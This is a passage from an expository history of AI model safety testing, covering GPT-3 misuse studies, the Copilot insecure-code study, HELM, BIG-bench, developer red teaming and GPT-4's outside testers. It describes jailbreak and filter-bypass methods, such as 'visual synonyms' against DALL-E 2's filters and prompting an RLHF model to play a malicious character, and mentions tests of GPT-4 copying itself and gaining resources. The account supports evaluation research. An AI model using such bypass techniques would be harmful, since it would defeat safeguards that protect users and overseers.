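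Lim and colleagues used a beta version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote that getting into the beta took between five days and six months and required a good use case. As a defence, they wanted to detect machine-written text by checking how predictable each word was, but they had no direct access to the model, and OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most 100 candidate words. They still found that people used words outside the top 100 about seven times as often as GPT-3 did.

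### Convincing text and actual harm

None of these studies showed that GPT-3 had radicalised anyone, changed an election or caused a real theft. A sceptic could say they showed only that the model wrote convincing text, which extremists, propagandists and criminals already had plenty of.

McGuffie and Newhouse based their prompts on research into radicalisation. They tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce features thought to draw people in, such as a strong group identity and the impression of a large and active movement. This makes their examples more relevant than a random collection of hateful posts. But they acknowledged that researchers still did not understand exactly how online radicalisation leads to violence, so nobody could say how many more recruits a forum full of machine-written posts would attract.

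CSET had a more direct answer because it measured a change in opinion. It also argued that its results were a low estimate, since a government with more resources and fewer scruples could get more out of such a model. This is a reasonable point about GPT-3's writing, but it does not show that governments would use such a model or that their campaigns would work. CSET itself called a future of automated disinformation plausible but not inevitable, and said it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to use such systems.

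A later experiment compared GPT-3's articles with real propaganda. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. US respondents read either articles from covert foreign campaigns or GPT-3's articles on the same six topics. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that GPT-3's articles were nearly as compelling as the real ones. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that the model could do much of a campaign's writing. The harm from that would still depend on how harmful the original propaganda is.

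The Singapore team measured actual clicks, which are closer to harm than a survey answer. Its study had the most realistic outcome of the three but the weakest statistics. None of the teams could ethically radicalise volunteers or steal their money to test whether the model made it easier. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat these studies as estimates of damage, but a weaker reason to dismiss them as capability tests, since writing is a large part of the work in all three activities.

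### Whether the findings changed OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's experience partly supports the sceptics. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies, which its first risk assessments had emphasised less than influence operations. However, OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent government campaign would have tried to avoid detection.

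The same post is the best evidence that the studies influenced OpenAI. In it, OpenAI wrote that internal and external research had shaped its early rules and monitoring, including its focus on misleading political content, but it did not credit any of the three studies with a particular change. Its ban on radicalisation was in place three months before McGuffie and Newhouse published. Middlebury's researchers had tried the interface before launch, so they may have contributed to that ban, but OpenAI has not said so.

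CSET's study more closely matches a later change of view at OpenAI. The company had at first limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long misleading articles. It then came to think that short messages amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk, and CSET had found GPT-3 best at short messages. But OpenAI attributed the change to its own pilot study, in which the length limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

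There is no sign that the phishing test led OpenAI to restrict anything. The company already opposed such uses, and three months after the Black Hat talk it dropped the waiting list, saying it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. Researchers in supported countries could then start testing GPT-3 without OpenAI's approval, and those studying bias or misuse could apply for subsidised use.

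## Academic tests of Copilot and the broad benchmarks of 2022

While OpenAI still had a waiting list for GPT-3, five academics at New York University and the University of Calgary tested a model derived from it as ordinary users of Copilot. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had launched Copilot in June 2021. Copilot works inside a text editor and suggests how to continue the code. Its model belonged to the Codex family, which OpenAI had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on code from GitHub.

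A lot of public code has security flaws, and a model trained on it could repeat them. OpenAI had checked early Codex models for only one kind of flaw, poor encryption settings, and had called for a larger study. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) carried one out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* within about two months of Copilot's launch, while it was still a technical preview, an early version that programmers could use.

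### Building scenarios from known weaknesses

The team started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2021, compiled by the American non-profit MITRE. One of these is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, such as a login box, and the program runs them. The researchers left out seven weaknesses, mostly because they could not detect them from the code in a single file. For each of the other 18, they prepared three unfinished programs. None contained the weakness yet, but an obvious way of finishing each one would introduce it.

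Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each program and discarded any that would not compile. They checked the rest with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans code for known flaws, or by hand where CodeQL was unsuitable. They looked only for the weakness each scenario was about and counted code as safe unless it was definitely vulnerable. They did not check whether the code did what the user wanted.

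They also tried 17 versions of a single SQL injection prompt, and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Scenarios | Number | Programs | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common software weaknesses | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Versions of one SQL injection prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Chip designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | about 40% |

In the first set, half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38 percent of the Python programs. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios, which matters because beginners may simply accept it.

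### What the 40 percent measures

The 40 percent figure comes from situations the researchers chose because a serious flaw was possible. In plenty of ordinary code no such flaw is possible, so the figure doesn't measure how often Copilot produced insecure code in everyday use. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) later examined Copilot's code in real projects. According to a review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets in that study had security issues. The two figures are hard to compare because programmers in the real projects had already decided which of Copilot's suggestions to keep.

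The 40 percent figure could also be too low, because a program that passed the check for one weakness might contain another. Pearce and colleagues did not ask human programmers to complete the same scenarios, so their study does not show whether Copilot made software less secure.

The 17 versions of the SQL injection prompt are more useful to someone designing a capability test. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. Adding a safe database function elsewhere in the file reduced this to 0 of 18, while adding a vulnerable one instead raised it to 17 of 18. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" did not help, with 10 of 25 programs vulnerable, although the increase from 6 could easily be chance in such a small sample. The surrounding file had much more effect than the instruction because Copilot continued whatever kind of code it was given. A tester who changes only the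 wording of a request could therefore miss most of what a model can do.

The researchers had only ordinary user access, so they had to request completions by hand, and GitHub limited how many they could request. They could not see Copilot's default settings or a version number, and GitHub could change the model at any time. They therefore saved every output and published their scenarios and code as the *Copilot CWE Scenarios Dataset* (2021). This allowed other researchers to repeat the work, and *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of it. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* reports that newer versions had improved but still generated insecure code.

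### Writing insecure code and attacking systems

In its announcement, *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time*, the NYU Center for Cybersecurity stated that about 40 percent of the programs had flaws "that could be exploited by an attacker". But Pearce and colleagues wrote that they did not consider exploitability, which depends on who the attacker is and what the attacker can access.

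Even if every flaw had been exploitable, the study would have shown that Copilot's users were at risk, not that Copilot could attack anyone. To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw in code that someone else wrote, work out what input will trigger it, get past any other defences and use the access. The study tested none of these steps. It measured mistakes in Copilot's code, which the researchers thought it had picked up from its training data. For example, Copilot kept suggesting ways of protecting passwords that experts had once considered safe but no longer did.

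A model's rate of insecure code could even fall as its ability to attack rises, because a model that is better at security should both make fewer mistakes and find more of them in other people's code. A low rate of insecure code on the Copilot scenarios is therefore good for Copilot's users, but it is not evidence that the model would be useless to an attacker.

Accidental flaws can still do a lot of damage if thousands of programmers accept the same bad suggestion. A company can reduce that risk by scanning the suggestions, and Pearce and colleagues recommended using Copilot with security tools. But scanning would do little to stop a user who deliberately asks a model for help with an attack.

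### BIG-bench

Other academics tried to measure the general abilities of language models. The largest such effort was BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), which Srivastava et al. published in 2022. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, and teams from OpenAI and Google took part. Human experts also attempted the tasks so that researchers could compare the models with people.

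Most later work with BIG-bench focused on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists GPT-3, Google's PaLM and several internal Google models among those that fell short when prompted directly. Outsiders could help write the tasks, but only people with access to Google's internal models could run the tasks on them.

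The hard tasks include working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which proposed a harder replacement, identified skills in them such as spatial understanding, arithmetic, deduction and humour. None of these is a dangerous capability, though a person planning an attack would need several of them. The tasks typically required only a few steps of reasoning, and eight of the 23 had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those questions right. A good score shows that a model has some of the general skills that harmful work requires, but not that it can combine them.

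### HELM's 30 models

In November 2022 Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a benchmark that allowed a more direct comparison between companies' models. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, each a set of test questions for one kind of use. On the 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, they measured up to seven properties, including accuracy, fairness, toxicity and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The other 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks in more depth.

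Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. Some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same scenarios, which made them hard to compare. HELM raised the average to 96 percent.

Ten of the models were open, 17 had limited access, usually through a paid interface like OpenAI's, and three were closed to the public. The closed models included one from Anthropic and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher were missing, although Liang and colleagues expected both to be quite accurate. The Stanford team made about 17 million queries, spent $38,001 on commercial interfaces, and used about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open models. A large university group could afford this, but it could not test closed models without the developers' cooperation.

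The missing models matter because the best models tested were not open. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate overall, followed by the Microsoft and Nvidia model, and open models were behind on every core scenario. Academics who could study only downloadable models would have underestimated the leading companies' models.

HELM could also underestimate the models it did test. To compare them fairly, Liang and colleagues gave every model simple prompts with the same five worked examples, but the prompt that works best for one model may work worst for another. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Meta's OPT got 79.1 percent when each answer was presented separately and 30.2 percent, close to guessing, when the answers to the same questions were listed together. The researchers acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would probably produce better results, and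 left this to future work. Using the same prompts for every model suits a benchmark, but an attacker will keep changing the prompt until one works.

### HELM's disinformation tests

HELM had seven groups of targeted scenarios: language, knowledge, reasoning, copyright, disinformation, bias and toxicity. Only the disinformation scenarios directly tested whether a model could help someone run a harmful operation, and their design came from CSET's earlier study of GPT-3.

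Liang and colleagues used two of CSET's six writing tasks, partly because these needed only short texts and so could be tested efficiently on many models. In the first task, the model wrote headlines supporting a given claim. CSET had used a single prompt for this task, while HELM used 87 claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The second task reused CSET's 11 prompts for messages that set social groups against each other or urged a religious group to vote in a certain way.

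The largest models, particularly those from OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote realistic headlines that supported the claim. Results were more mixed when the models had to encourage people to do something. HELM extended CSET's work from one company's models to many, and showed that OpenAI's models were not the only ones that could write misleading headlines.

Liang and colleagues also noted that a campaign needs a way to spread its messages, which they did not test. They added that if people have to edit the model's texts heavily, using it may cost about as much as hiring writers. HELM's results therefore don't show how much a model would help a real campaign.

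The copyright test had another limit. It checked whether models would reproduce passages from books, but the researchers could afford only one answer per prompt. They warned that approximating the worst case would require many answers. One answer per prompt would be even less informative about a rare and dangerous behaviour, as Kaur's calculation implies.

None of HELM's scenarios tested whether a model could break into computers, help to make a weapon or operate without human control.

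### A warning from drug discovery

Researchers demonstrated a dangerous weapons-related capability in this period, but in specialised drug-design software. A Swiss arms-control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers tried such misuse with their own software, which generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons, in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

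King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic. That goes beyond the evidence, because the software had only predicted their toxicity and nobody made or tested any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is more careful. It says the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect such software, which is worrying whether or not the molecules are as toxic as predicted.

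Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the software could nevertheless speed up the development of weapons. They can both be right, because a list of candidates saves time for a group that can already make and test chemicals but is much less useful to a group without those skills.

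The question came from outside the company, but the company tested its own product, so this was not external testing. The researchers had worked on such software for years and had full access to it, but they wrote that the thought of its misuse "had never previously struck us". Full access is therefore not enough if nobody thinks to look for the danger. The researchers later briefed the White House's science office on their findings.

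The demonstration also reveals nothing about how much a general text model could help with chemistry, which outside experts would examine in GPT-4.

### What later testers could use

Later testers could reuse the Copilot study's method of starting from a catalogue of known problems, turning each into a small task, running it many times and varying the prompt. BIG-bench contributed human baselines, which testers need to judge whether a model matches an expert. HELM published its software and all of its prompts and answers, so others could add new models and tests. The benchmarks also gave many researchers experience in testing language models, and some worked on more than one. Mirac Suzgun, for example, contributed to HELM and led the work on BIG-Bench Hard.

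Once a test is published, however, its questions can end up in a later model's training data. Liang and colleagues had only a limited understanding of how far this had already happened. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes deliberately training "cheating" models on the test questions of HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios. In a test of dangerous capabilities, memorised answers could make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the questions themselves might help an attacker. The openness that made the Copilot study easy to repeat is therefore less suitable for tests involving weapons.

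This work also could not give the public much warning before a release, because programmers were already using Copilot when Pearce and colleagues tested it, and many of HELM's models were already on sale. HELM included three models that the public could not use, but it was meant to compare models rather than to advise a company on whether to release one.

The Copilot study and HELM also tested one answer at a time, whereas a cyberattack or an attempt at autonomous replication takes many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step task only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99 percent per step, it would succeed about 82 percent of the time. A modest improvement on a benchmark could therefore turn a model that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds. A model that corrects its mistakes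 could do better still, but testers can find that out only if they let it act, see the result and try again.

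## Developers' own red teaming and the models no outsider tested

Before 2023, outsiders mostly tested OpenAI's models. DeepMind, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others also introduced powerful language models between 2020 and 2022, but for most of these the only recorded pre-release safety tests are the developer's own.

### What developers reported about ten models

Developers' own tests mostly looked for offensive and biased text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and analysed its toxicity and bias. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how Google hired online workers to provoke its chatbot LaMDA. Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3 and tested it on hate speech, stereotypes and toxic text, as Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported in *OPT* (2022).

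The table counts people as outside testers only if they designed or judged the test themselves. Hired workers who followed a developer's instructions therefore appear in the last column.

| Model | Developer and date | Outside testing reported before public release | Developer's own published safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, June 2020 | Middlebury had early access and studied extremist text | Preliminary risk assessment |
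| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, October 2021 | HELM, a general benchmark with some disinformation tasks | Bias |
| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | None reported | Toxicity, bias, automated red teaming |
| LaMDA | Google, January 2022 | None reported | Crowdworkers' attempts to break safety rules |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | None reported | Toxicity, bias |
| 52B assistant | Anthropic, 2022 | HELM, as above | Crowdworkers' red teaming |
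| OPT-175B | Meta, May 2022 | None reported | Hate speech, stereotypes, toxicity |
| BLOOM | BigScience, July 2022 | None reported from outside the project | Bias |
| Galactica | Meta, November 2022 | None reported | Toxicity, bias, truthfulness |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, November 2022 | None reported | A list of known weaknesses |

"None reported" means that the developer named no outside tester when it introduced the model, though an outsider may still have tested it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) says that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong reasons to keep the findings private, because they can be embarrassing or sensitive.

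ChatGPT is the most doubtful entry among the models no outsider tested. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states that OpenAI has used outside red teams for its frontier deployments since DALL-E 2, its image generator of April 2022. That would include ChatGPT if OpenAI counted it as a frontier deployment, but the paper's list of published reports on such work goes straight from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4. If outsiders did test ChatGPT, the launch announcement did not describe what they had looked for.

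Two other entries are hard to classify. BLOOM came from BigScience, a project of many volunteer researchers from different institutions, so it had no clear boundary between insiders and outsiders. Google ran the BIG-bench tests on PaLM itself, but outsiders wrote many of the tasks.

A missing test also matters less if the public cannot use the model. Gopher and PaLM were available only inside their companies in 2022, whereas anyone in a supported country could sign up for ChatGPT on the day it launched. None of the three models with reported outside testing had a reported test for computer attacks, weapons or autonomous action.

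### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The most detailed account of a developer's own red teaming comes from Anthropic, where Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, to chat with an AI assistant and try "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the assistant offered two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, which usually took one to four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks this way, about eight times as many as in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an earlier public collection.

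Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a scoring model that predicted which answers people would find less harmful, and then used this model to make other versions of the assistant safer. It compared four versions, each in three sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

| Version | How it worked | Effect of size on the harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation showed the model the format | Little change |
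| Prompted | 14 sample conversations showed helpful, honest and harmless answers | Little change |
| Rejection sampling | The system wrote 16 answers and offered the two with the best scores | Little change, but hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewarded the model for answers with good scores | Larger models were harder to attack |

The RLHF result is the study's best-known finding, but it depends on the scoring model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. Since RLHF had trained the assistant to get good scores, Ganguli and colleagues expected it to do well on this measure. The larger RLHF models may have been safer, or only better at getting good scores.

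Rejection sampling has a different problem. Its answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive, so its good score partly reflects unhelpfulness.

The comparison between the plain and prompted versions is more useful for testers. Anthropic had previously found that the 14 sample conversations made its models less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. But the prompted version was no harder to attack than the plain one when people could change their approach. A safeguard that works on a fixed list of prompts can therefore fail against someone trying to get past it.

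Judging the attacks was also difficult. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of them, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to at most 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and excluded the attacker's own.

The exercise came close to testing for dangerous capabilities. Some workers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, but Anthropic did not know whether they could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Anthropic also asked workers to rate how actionable the answers were, which is closer to what a dangerous-capability test measures, but it did not report the ratings because they gave no clear signal. Nobody asked for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking outside organisations with the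 relevant expertise to do such testing in future.

### Why hired crowdworkers are not independent testers

The crowdworkers were closer to survey respondents than to paid consultants, who examine a system and write a judgement of it. Anthropic chose the models, wrote the instructions, analysed the results and decided what to publish. The workers did not know which version they were attacking, and they had no way to ask for better access or advise against a release. They might seem to count as outside testers under the broad definition only because they were not employees.

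Google gave its workers even less freedom. It wrote a list of safety objectives and collected about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, in some of which workers tried to make the chatbot violate those objectives. *LaMDA* explains that other workers then marked each answer against the same list. Their marks would not have revealed a dangerous ability that Google had not thought to include.

Pay also affected how people worked. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a group, changing only the group and the first letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. A few Anthropic staff who knew the system well found that they could attack the RLHF model by asking it to play a malicious character. This type of attack does not appear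 in the published data, which came from hundreds of paid workers.

Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful, and it published the attacks so that other researchers could reanalyse them. This made the study unusually easy to check, even though it was not independent.

### A language model that attacks another

Hiring people for red teaming is slow and expensive, so DeepMind tried to automate it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of Gopher to write questions to attack a chatbot version of Gopher, and a smaller model to judge whether each answer was offensive.

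The researchers began by having Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, and the chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for questions that led to offensive answers. In the most aggressive version, over 40 percent of the questions drew offensive answers, but the questions were repetitive, and 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Less aggressive training produced questions about as varied and as hard as those that paid people had written for Bot Adversarial Dialogues.

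Besides insults, the method revealed that the chatbot repeated passages from its training data, gave out real phone numbers as its own and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others.

Automation makes it much easier to look for rare faults. By Kaur's formula, 500,000 harmless answers would be about as informative about a one-in-100,000 fault as AdvBench's 520 prompts are about a one-in-100 fault. This holds only for the kinds of questions the attacking model writes, and only if the judging model recognises harmful answers. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed judge could miss whole types of failure.

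For dangerous capabilities, the judge is the harder part to build. A small model can learn to recognise an insult from examples, but DeepMind's set-up had no way to check whether a chemical recipe would work. A program could do some of the judging for computer attacks, for example by checking whether the model's code gets into a practice server. DeepMind did not try this with Gopher, and outsiders could not because the model was closed.

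### The 23 outsiders who tested DALL-E 2

OpenAI used outside testers in a more organised way for DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In February 2022, two months before announcing it, the company invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI chose them for their expertise in particular areas. Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with their own use of crowdworkers, whose knowledge they could not assess. The testers looked for problems including bias, harassment and exploitation, disinformation, and the use of copyrighted material and trademarks.

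The testers found they could get sexually explicit pictures past OpenAI's filters by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like a forbidden subject without naming it. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened the filters before it deployed the system. This is good evidence that outside testing changed a product, because their account links the fix to a specific flaw.

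The testers may also have influenced the release. They recommended giving only trusted users access to DALL-E 2 at first, and OpenAI initially limited it to about 400 people, including its own employees and board members, for non-commercial use. OpenAI might have done this anyway, since it had also released GPT-2 and GPT-3 gradually. But companies had used GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still studying its biases. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox in 2021 that this might need to change for future models.

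OpenAI soon loosened the restriction. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May and that the company would soon add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. OpenAI opened a wider beta in July. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were eager to release the system because competitors were catching up.

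Developers sometimes released models with flaws they had already found. OpenAI's document on DALL-E 2's risks showed how the system stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants, but OpenAI began the preview without solving the problem. It later changed how DALL-E 2 depicted people when the user had not specified their race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

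OpenAI's later accounts agree with the main facts. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also dates the outside experts' work to early 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe the earlier work on GPT-3 and Codex only as "preliminary risk assessments". Their history omits the earlier outside testing by GPT-2's university partners, but DALL-E 2 still seems to have been the first model for which OpenAI assembled a team of outsiders to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

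The team had limited independence. In the process Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI's staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, and they decide which version of a model the outsiders get. Early access could also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, which might make them reluctant to risk losing that access. Ahmad and colleagues call for "externally specified thresholds" to accompany red teaming, but neither they nor Vox mention any finding that would have stopped DALL-E 2's release.

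An image generator like DALL-E 2 has few of the abilities that later testers worried about. It could not write code or plan an attack, and disinformation was its main overlap with Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI recruited outside experts again six months later for GPT-4, when the choice of specialists mattered much more.

### Testing after an open release

Meta and BigScience dealt with the shortage of outside testing by giving researchers their models' weights. Zhang and colleagues argued that the whole research community should decide what counts as harm or bias, and that it could do so only if it had models to study.

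Anyone could download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups or industrial laboratories who asked for it. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was available to anyone who accepted its licence.

Researchers who had a model's weights could be sure that the developer had not changed it between experiments, as Pearce and colleagues could not with Copilot. Cost was still an obstacle. OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so just loading it required at least five of the 80-gigabyte chips on which Meta had trained it. Fine-tuning the whole model takes several times as much memory.

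Open models lagged behind the best closed ones in HELM, so a negative result for OPT also revealed little about the leading companies' newest models.

The main disadvantage is that by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model. In November 2022, for example, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing nonsense. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

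Releasing OPT-175B may have added little new danger, since most developers could already use GPT-3 by May 2022 and OPT-175B was no better. But McGuffie and Newhouse had worried less about GPT-3 itself than about a copy without OpenAI's controls, and an OPT user could run something close to that. Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B showed slightly more stereotyped bias than GPT-3, scoring 69.5 against 67.2 on a test where lower is better. They suspected that training on unmoderated social media posts partly explained its differences from GPT-3. Those posts could plausibly also have made it better at imitating extremist forums, but Meta reported no outside test of that before release.

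A developer can let outsiders test a model before releasing it openly. OpenAI gave its partners access to the full GPT-2 model months before publishing it, so they could study it while the company could still decide not to release it. Meta could have done the same with OPT by giving the weights to a few outside teams first and waiting for their results.

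## The outside experts who tested GPT-4 from August 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangers in it. It had recruited more than 50 by the time it released the model on 14 March 2023. Earlier outside tests of language models had mostly covered bias and persuasive or fraudulent text. The GPT-4 testers also examined whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction or break into computers, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether it could copy itself and gain resources.

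The main source on their work is the system card at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It describes their findings in a few pages of prose, with almost no numbers.

### Who took part and which models they used

OpenAI looked for people with experience in fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), industry trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. The card doesn't say how the fifty people were divided among these 13 fields, though an even split would put about four in each. Ahmad and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI's priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities.

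The GPT-4 System Card names 41 testers, including Andrew Lohn, who had worked on CSET's study of GPT-3. It states that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans.

The testers used GPT-4-early, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI did not focus on the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, because experts found it hard to use. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

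GPT-4-early was a good choice for finding dangerous capabilities because refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do. But OpenAI wrote that the final version had a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) than the versions ARC had tested, and was better at solving problems in some cases. Results from the early version may therefore overstate how readily the released model would help with harm and understate how much help it could give. The card also didn't cover custom fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what someone could get GPT-4 to do by training it further.

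OpenAI acknowledged that it had selected people with particular educational and professional backgrounds, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its recruiting had probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It also wrote that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks" and that it had cherry-picked the examples in the system card.

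### Weapons research with GPT-4 and with a search engine

The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could understand. The model also gave testers useful feedback on plans for acquiring materials and equipment.

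Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay or ruin a project. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the model tended to be vague or inaccurate when asked for instructions with many steps. The testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that making a weapon also requires materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences often make hard to get.

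The comparison with search engines improved on Middlebury's work on GPT-2, which had no such baseline. But OpenAI did not report how many questions there were, so "some cases" could mean two questions out of five or two out of a hundred. It also did not report how many testers there were, how long a typical question took, or who judged the accuracy.

The order of the searches could also affect the result. Someone who has just spent three hours on a question with a search engine will answer it faster with GPT-4, because they already know much of the answer. A controlled trial would avoid this by randomly assigning each person to one tool, but the card doesn't describe random assignment.

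It's also unclear how far the result applies to beginners. OpenAI judged that GPT-4's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, but it had picked the testers for their expertise. A beginner might waste weeks on a wrong answer that an expert can recognise and discard, but could also save more time than an expert who already knows where to look. Testing beginners would have shown which effect was larger.

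### Software flaws, exploits and phishing

OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help people find and exploit flaws in software. The model could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window. It was poor at building exploits, which are code or input that use a flaw to attack a system. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and worse at finding new kinds of flaw.

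This came much closer to testing attacking ability than the Copilot study, which measured mistakes in the model's own code. It is reasonable evidence that GPT-4, used in this way, could not carry out a sophisticated attack. But the card doesn't report how many flaws the experts tried, how often an exploit failed, or whether the model could run its code and correct it after an error. The released model's longer context window would also have let it examine more code at once, although this alone would not have made it better at writing exploits.

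The experts also tested social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. GPT-4 had trouble listing targets and using recent information, but it wrote realistic messages if the tester supplied background about the target. One tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. The Singapore team had counted how many people clicked on its GPT-3 emails, but OpenAI reported no click rate for GPT-4.

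The system card also didn't measure how well GPT-4 could produce propaganda. OpenAI wrote that the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It expected GPT-4 to be better at this than GPT-3 because of its general abilities, not because OpenAI had repeated CSET's six tasks.

### A chemistry test with five tools

One tester connected GPT-4 to a search of scientific papers, a database of molecules, a web search, a program that checked whether a compound was for sale, and another that proposed modifications to compounds. Starting from dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 had to find compounds that worked in a similar way, modify them to get one that nobody had patented, and find a supplier. It found alternatives that were for sale.

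An excerpt in the card shows GPT-4 recovering from a mistake. It gave the modification program the name of a compound, but the program required a text code for the compound's structure and returned an error. GPT-4 then used the molecule database to get the code. Neither the Copilot study nor HELM gave models a chance to recover from a mistake.

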